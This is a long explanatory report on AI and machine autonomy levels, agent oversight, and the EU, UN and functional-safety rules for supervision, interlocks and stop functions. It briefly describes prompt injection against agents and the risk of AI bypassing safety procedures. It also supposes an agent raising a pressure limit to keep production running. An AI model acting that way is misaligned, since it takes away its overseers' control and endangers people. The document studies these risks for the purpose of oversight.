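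These rates show that the user gets fewer requests, but they don't measure how many harmful actions the classifier lets through. The programmer Simon Willison prefers Claude Code's similar "auto mode" to constant approvals because "confirmation fatigue is real". But he points out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of one set of cases. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. An automatic check also has to resist these instructions.

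### AI research as a workplace

AI companies use their agents to do AI research and measure how much of it the agents can do. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of a set of research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Staff had delegated these tasks to agents, and each would take a person two to four hours. "Unaided" means without help between receiving a task and completing it, so a person still had to choose the task and assign it. The 46% is the success rate for delegated tasks of that length, not the share of OpenAI's research that runs without people.

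Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models, so the average depends on the mix of tasks. If agents did only these two jobs in equal numbers, their average success rate would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks were writing serving code, it would be about 39%, with no change in the agents' ability. Some of the rise since March could therefore come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, although they may equally have begun to delegate harder ones.

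Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved, because somebody has to check the failures too. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. At a success rate of 23%, handing the task over saves an average of 0.69 hours of work but requires 0.5 hours of checking, a net gain of about 11 minutes. At 46%, the net gain is about 53 minutes. These figures leave out the cost of running the agents, and OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

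OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Yet in October, agents failed or needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so an agent that can do several days' work on a suitable problem can still be unreliable on a shorter one. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work. That figure measures volume, and so much output from agents that often need help also requires a lot of checking.

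In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude led this work under human supervision. In terms of autonomy levels, it had taken over much of the decision-making and the work itself, while people continued to monitor it.

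The two companies' percentages aren't comparable because Anthropic's is a share of all its research and development work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks of a particular length. An agent could finish 46% of its assigned tasks unaided even if the laboratory assigned it only a tenth of the work.

Having Claude lead a quarter of the work doesn't make research a quarter cheaper or several times faster. If Claude did 26% of the work and supervising it took no time, people would have the other 74% left to do, and the research would go about 35% faster. Claude's help with that 74% would speed it up further. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI in August, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast.

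Humans did most of the planning in the Claude Code sessions up to April, but that may change. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. As agents get better at choosing the next step, researchers have less reason to do it themselves and will be left mainly with supervision.

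### What companies say they permit

Surveys can cover companies whose logs aren't public. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), a survey of practitioners, is the closest to the people who build agents. Anthropic cites it as finding that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people.

Surveys of executives suggest that as more companies deploy AI agents, more of them also restrict what the agents may decide. Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, cites a survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The share of technology companies that had identified high-risk uses in which AI may not decide autonomously rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter, and by then all of the technology companies were deploying agents.

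In its own summary for the third quarter of 2026, KPMG gives a lower figure for all industries, reporting that 49% of organisations "have defined high-risk scenarios where autonomous AI decision-making is prohibited". A company can define such a scenario in a policy document without blocking the agent technically. The other 51% may include companies that never needed a list of prohibited decisions because their agents only give advice. A rising share could therefore mean either that companies are restricting their agents more or that more companies have begun to let agents act and need to set limits.

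The 45-point rise among technology companies also looks fast for a change in policy. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the previous quarter covered 100 technology leaders at US organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, and it doesn't include the 22% baseline. With 100 respondents in each quarter, chance could account for about 12 points of the rise. But other answers in the survey moved almost as much. The share of leaders who said that access to cheaper models was influencing their strategy rose by 40 points in one quarter. Such swings may be partly due to different respondents or a different reading of the question.

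KPMG has asked about human control in several ways, so its survey results don't form a single trend. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025) asked whether companies were comfortable with autonomous agents at all, and KPMG asked about particular controls the next quarter.

| Quarter | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Not yet comfortable with autonomous agents, and will require a human in the loop | 61% |
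| Q4 2025 | Restrict agents' access to sensitive data without human oversight | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | Use human-in-the-loop controls across high-risk workflows | Nearly half |
| Q3 2026 | Have defined high-risk scenarios in which autonomous decisions are prohibited | 49% |
| Q3 2026, technology only, from Blake | Have identified high-risk uses in which autonomous decisions are barred | 67% |

Many companies also let people overrule an AI system without setting a rule for when they should. In the second quarter of 2026, 40% of technology leaders told KPMG that exceeding a preset risk threshold would trigger an override, and 23% said that people decided case by case without formal criteria. The share without formal criteria was 33% in KPMG's *Quarterly AI Pulse Survey* (2026), which covered 204 leaders across industries.

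Surveys of executives give conflicting results on whether companies' AI controls are good enough. KPMG found that 73% were confident in their ability to manage AI risks at scale, up from 57% a quarter earlier. In the same month, EY (2026) reported from its survey of senior AI executives that processes and controls were not keeping pace with autonomous systems. Both firms sell advice on AI governance, and these findings reflect executives' opinions rather than tests of whether the controls work.

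The number of companies that use agents depends on how "use" and "agent" are defined. KPMG describes the same 62% of organisations as "reporting deployment" in one place and as "building, testing, or deploying" agents in another. Accounting Today's *Agentic AI deployments more than doubled over 2025* quotes KPMG executive Steve Chase as saying that leaders had adopted "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent". If a company stops counting a simple chatbot as an agent, its reported use falls even if its actual use hasn't changed. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) asked about a later stage, scaling, in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. They found that 40% of large organisations were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%.

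### Permission, use and capability

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But when Anthropic compared this estimate with use of Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's estimate for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

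Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, but cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable. METR measures how long a task would take a person, while the logs record how long the model runs. If a model took 20 minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours, the logs would show a short turn even though there was no overhang.

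Some of the gap is also sensible. A 50% success rate is convenient for comparing models, but few companies would let an agent act alone if half its results were wrong. ExxonMobil, for example, deliberately lets its agents do less than they can.

The gap between stated permission and actual use is harder to measure. Executives describe what a whole company permits, while a developer who turns on automatic approval decides for one session. The two can be consistent, as when a firm bars autonomous decisions about credit but its programmers let a coding agent run for an hour without checking on it. Actual use can also conflict with company policy, and an executive who has never seen the agent's settings wouldn't know. A company can check by counting the prohibited actions its agents carried out last month without anyone's approval.

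## What rules and safety standards require

As a machine does more of the work, legal duties tend to shift from the person watching it to the company that built it. Rules for closely supervised systems require a competent monitor. With conditional autonomy, somebody must be ready to take over, and with high autonomy, a remote supervisor must be able to stop the machine. The maker also has to show that the machine is safe before selling it and report what goes wrong afterwards. Most of these laws don't name autonomy levels, but the duties they impose roughly follow this order.

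### A competent monitor

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI. This category includes AI that helps to run critical infrastructure or to decide who gets a job, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

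- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

These measures must suit the system's risks, its context and its "level of autonomy", though the article does not define a scale of levels. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision. For some systems, a company might comply by having one engineer watch error rates and step in when they rise.

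Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is easy to overlook, as the operators' phone calls in Yokkaichi showed.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026) narrowed the Act's definition of "safety component". Under the amendment, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only optimises performance has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. A program that saves steam on a column would therefore probably not count if the column has separate interlocks, but it might if there are none.

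The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists the new dates for AI systems. *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (Murphy, 2026) gives the date for machinery.

| EU rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
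| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

A company may keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly. If the developer keeps retraining the model, someone will have to decide when retraining counts as a significant change.

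Under the Machinery Regulation, designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" (EUR-Lex, 2026). This fits the driving studies, in which people looked away from the road more when automation was on. Seating an operator in front of a screen for a whole shift might satisfy a rule that requires human monitoring, but it conflicts with this one. The designer has to provide a way to draw the operator's attention when it is needed.

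### A person ready to take over

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, was the first binding international rule for conditional driving systems. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

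The regulation defines "ready to take over" in terms a car can measure. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must keep checking for signs of availability such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds. A driver who has fallen asleep should therefore get a warning and then a request to take over, long before the system reaches its limit.

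If the driver does not respond to the request, the car must slow down and stop by itself. It normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before starting this manoeuvre, and at 130 km/h it covers about 360 metres in that time. Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time in experiments, although drivers needed about as long again to steer steadily.

The UN rule is stricter than the driving standard J3016, which does not require a Level 3 car to stop safely if the driver fails to respond. However, a car that complies with the UN rule may stop in its own lane, which can be dangerous on a fast motorway. Such a car therefore offers more protection than J3016 requires for conditional autonomy, but does not necessarily have high autonomy.

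A broader draft UN rule covers systems that do the whole driving task, with or without a person as the fallback. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. The draft would require the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that the system is safe in its operating domain, rather than prescribing each manoeuvre. Regulators can prescribe manoeuvres for a car that only keeps its lane on a motorway, but they could hardly do so for a taxi that has to deal with fire engines and traffic signals that are out.

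### A remote supervisor with a working stop

The EU's Machinery Regulation is the most specific of these laws about remote supervision. It covers factory equipment and off-road machines, including haul trucks, and has special requirements for "autonomous mobile machinery". Where such a machine needs a supervisor, the regulation limits the supervisor's remote actions to stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and state. The machine must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see it and its working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. It must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off.

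The haul truck's supervisor approved a path around the rock, which seems to go beyond these three actions. To comply, the mine could have the truck work out the path itself and limit the supervisor to restarting it. Alternatively, the mine could use a separate remote control, for which the regulation has other requirements.

The truck must also carry out its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor has ordered an action, so a mistaken order to start should not send it into a person standing in front of it. This requirement is worthwhile because remote staff can make mistakes, as when a remote agent gave a Waymo car wrong information in the school-bus incident.

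The supervisor must have "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and get an alert when something dangerous or unforeseen needs attention. The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor, but one person could hardly have a complete view of forty trucks that had all stopped at once. The machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect people, animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both.

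Most machines also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Under the regulation, it is a backup to other safeguards, "not a substitute for them". Where several machines work together, the emergency stop must also halt connected equipment that would be dangerous if left running. A lost network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not start unexpectedly when the connection returns. The two Australian trucks that stopped after a communications failure and then drove forward as operators tried to board would probably have failed that requirement.

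A remote stop depends on its communication link and software, so manufacturers must also protect safety software against tampering. In January 2026, manufacturers asked the European Commission to postpone these cybersecurity provisions because the relevant standards were not due until late that year (CECIMO, *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*, 2026).

In 2023, a working group of IMO, the UN shipping agency, agreed while preparing the code for autonomous ships that every such ship should have a human master to supervise it. The master may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. The code is voluntary for now, but IMO plans for a mandatory version to take effect in 2032. Until then, each country decides how far to apply the code to ships under its flag.

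### Separate interlocks and failure targets

Some dangers develop too fast for any supervisor to respond. If the pressure in a tank will reach its limit in ten seconds, a plant needs equipment that acts without human approval. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on such equipment responding correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes its general standard, IEC 61508, and process plants use a version called IEC 61511.

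An engineer first specifies what the interlock must do. An overview by IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. The engineer then works out how reliable the interlock has to be:

allowed failure probability = tolerable accident rate / accident rate without the interlock

Suppose that without an interlock a tank would burst and kill someone once every 10 years, and the company tolerates one such accident every 5,000 years. The interlock may then fail on at most one demand in 500, or 0.2%. If a mechanical relief valve already prevents nine out of ten of these accidents, the interlock has to reduce the remaining risk only 50-fold and may fail on up to 2% of demands.

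The standard groups these targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The ranges below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) and apply to interlocks that act only occasionally.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
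| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The tank needs SIL 2 without the relief valve and SIL 1 with it. A SIL is therefore a reliability target for one safety function and does not measure how autonomous the plant is. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that engineers instead use a failure rate per hour for equipment that acts continuously or very often.

The safety integrity level (SIL) an interlock meets depends on maintenance as well as design. An interlock can stay broken for months without anyone noticing because it hasn't been needed. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average. If technicians test it every year, a fault stays hidden for about six months on average, so the interlock is out of action 0.5% of the time and meets SIL 2. If they test it every four years, it is out of action 2% of the time and meets only SIL 1.

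The calculation also assumes that the controller and the interlock fail independently. The 61508 Association (2017) gives the risk of both failing together as a reason why plants normally separate them. If the controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once in 10 years and the interlock fails on 0.5% of demands, the tank would burst once in 2,000 years. If one in 20 of those pressure rises came from a faulty sensor that also fed the interlock, the tank would burst about once in 180 years. Adding a second interlock on the same sensor would hardly help. HSE recommends different technologies, such as relief valves, along with physical separation and independent power supplies.

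### Why learned controllers are hard to certify

Engineers can usually list how a relay or a short program might fail, but they can't predict what a neural network will do in every situation, because its behaviour comes from its training data. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025), a work on heavy machinery, calls this a major barrier to certification, because the standards require failure analysis and verified, predictable behaviour when something breaks. It also argues that such machines leave "no room for failures". However, every safety integrity level (SIL) permits some failures, so the difficulty is showing that a learned controller stays within the permitted rate.

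Testing alone is a slow way to show that a system is reliable enough. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails on less than 1% of demands. For SIL 3, which requires failure on less than 0.1% of demands, it would need about 3,000. The tests would have to resemble real emergencies, which are rare and often unforeseen, and strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the developer retrains the model.

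Running two copies of the same neural network doesn't protect against its errors, because both will make the same mistake on the same picture. Duplication works better for valves, since two from the same factory seldom jam in the same minute. IEC classes faults such as the network's as systematic, as opposed to random wear, and cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which 44% originated in the specification. Learned systems are especially prone to specification faults because engineers often use them for tasks that nobody can specify fully. Another 20% of the incidents came from changes made after the equipment entered service, which would now include retraining.

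*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a way to build a safety argument step by step as developers train a model, but stresses that the argument holds only for a particular system and its operating context. A safety argument for a controller at one mine would not automatically apply at a mine with steeper ramps.

A more common solution is to leave the learned controller uncertified and certify what surrounds it. The ISO/IEC (2024) technical report on functional safety and AI covers both AI inside a safety function and ordinary safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. Yokkaichi uses the second arrangement. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes something similar for cars, pairing a complex AI component with a simpler, verifiable monitor and a tested way to reach a safe state. The monitor would need its own sensors to avoid making the same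 errors as the AI.

The ISO/IEC report offers guidance but sets no requirements. A fuller specification is still in preparation, and the comment period for the part with worked examples closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

Security agencies have been cautious in the meantime. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners of critical infrastructure but has no legal force by itself. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US and Australia. NSA (2025), one of the nine, announced it on 3 December 2025.

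CISA and its partners warn that AI models can drift away from the process they describe, for example as equipment ages, and that AI can bypass safety procedures. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance ends by emphasising human decisions, failsafes and the detection of abnormal behaviour.

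Human oversight is compatible with functional safety, which takes urgent decisions away from people, if people decide in advance what the safety interlock does and approve any change to it or any period when it is switched off. In an emergency, the interlock then acts without waiting for them. An AI agent that could raise the pressure limit to keep production going would undermine both human oversight and the interlock, even if it never operated the valve.

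### Proof before use and reports afterwards

Without a standby operator, no one is in the cab to make up for a design fault, so the Machinery Regulation requires evidence of safety before sale. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as a learning machine changes its behaviour. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the maker must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, data and testing.

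A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The AI in the building trials retrained itself every day. A mobile machine could retrain daily under this rule only if retraining did not change its safety limits.

Makers can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must assess safety components that learn. One route is a type examination, in which that body checks the design and a sample machine. The certificate lasts at most five years. Software that changes monthly can change many times in that period, so it matters a great deal which changes require the maker to go back to the examiner.

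After the sale, the machine must record data on its software's safety decisions and keep them for a year. Authorities can request these records to check compliance. After an accident like the one in Tempe, the records would show whether the system had recognised the person and what it did next.

Duties to report accidents will come later. The July 2026 amendment moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements to avoid regulating it twice. According to EUR-Lex, the Commission has until August 2028 to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. For about a year and a half from January 2027, new autonomous machines will have to meet the rules on supervisors and safe design, but not the added requirements. The AI Act's deadline for reporting most serious incidents is 15 days.

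The draft UN rule for automated driving goes furthest in linking the two kinds of evidence. It would require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles in use and report safety problems. Regulators could then compare a manufacturer's original safety argument with what happened on the road. Experience with US crash reports suggests that the reports will be hard to interpret unless regulators also have mileage data and a common definition of a crash.

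### Safeguard or scapegoat

Critics of human oversight rules doubt that the people those rules require can do the job. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people wrongly hold an operator responsible when the operator had little control over an automated system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447.

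The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits her description fairly well. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, but the NTSB had also held Uber partly responsible.

An oversight rule can encourage this pattern if companies treat the person as a cure for a weak system. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a speaker named Walter says too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". The Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that this focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A reviewer with 72 proposals an hour will still not have time to read them after being warned about automation bias.

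There are still good reasons to keep the duty. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that technical safeguards leave some risks, and that people also have to judge matters such as fairness, which sensors cannot measure. People also sometimes prevent harm, like the Halden crews who dealt with their stuck valve.

Article 14 also requires providers to include features they might otherwise leave out: a way to stop the system and output that the overseer can understand. It does not make the overseer liable for every error. If legislators dropped this requirement, the operator of a failing system might face the same blame with fewer means of preventing the failure.

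Elish's argument is therefore strongest against rules that name a responsible person without checking what that person can do. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, proposed in 2022 that public agencies should have to show evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. Applied to industry, this would require the company that wants the autonomy to show that the overseer can notice a typical failure, has a control that works and has time to act, which Cruise's remote staff did not have.

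Functional safety standards suggest how demanding that test could be. In the study of AI agents' logs, reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, reducing errors by a factor of about 2.2. Even SIL 1 requires a factor of more than 10. The comparison is rough, because a wrong answer about an aquarium pass is much less serious than a burst tank, but a company should not treat such a reviewer as equivalent to an interlock.

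### Making oversight workable

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so, so having a person present is not sufficient. The paper distinguishes three increasingly demanding aims for the person: taking over when the AI fails, detecting errors that the AI has missed, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A company that needs only the first can spend its money on alerts and training for takeovers, while the second also requires independent information about what the AI has done.

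Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers, so that one person does not have to catch everything. In a mine, a supervisor could respond to stopped trucks during the shift. An engineer could look for patterns over several weeks and change the software or the road. If trucks keep stopping on the same wet ramp, the supervisor may reasonably treat each stop as a nuisance, and only the engineer would see that the ramp is the problem. A compliance officer could check that both are doing their part and that the mine is meeting its legal duties. The framework came out of a research seminar, and its layers still need testing in workplaces.

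Overseers also need better options than shutting everything down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls for systems that people can change temporarily without ending the process. An emergency stop ends the work. An intervention in this sense lets the system resume afterwards, and takes one of several forms:

- pausing the system until a situation has passed;
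- taking over the detailed control for a while;
- changing a threshold or rule for the case at hand;
- trying out a change to learn how the system responds.

A maintenance program might predict from fluctuating pressure that a pump will fail, and order a new one. The plant's operator could reject the order and keep a spare ready, or raise the alarm threshold for this pump and see whether it fails. At a mine, a supervisor might lower the trucks' top speed on a wet ramp until the evening. The lower limit should expire automatically, and the system should show clearly that it has, so that nobody has to remember to restore the normal limit.

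Herrmann adds that interventions should be exceptional. If the supervisor has to slow the trucks every time it rains, the engineers should change the software. Frequent interventions are therefore useful evidence for Gaube's second layer, provided the system records them.

Some of these interventions would be hard to reconcile with the Machinery Regulation, which allows a remote supervisor only three actions and bars changes to settings that could create a hazard. Lowering a speed limit is usually harmless, but raising an alarm threshold may not be, so a designer could let the supervisor tighten limits freely and require an engineer's approval to loosen them. Even the safe changes would have to be made outside the regulation's supervisory function, which seems stricter than necessary.

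AI agents that work only with software have no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), says that governance for agents is only beginning to emerge. Its companion report lists ten principles for managing agents, with interruptibility and human oversight as separate items. The separation makes sense because a person can oversee an agent closely and still have no good way to stop it, as Knight Capital's engineers found with their order router.

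Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If it stops after debiting one account but before crediting another, the books will be wrong. The developer has to decide which steps must finish together and how to undo the rest, much as the designer of a haul truck has to decide where it may park.
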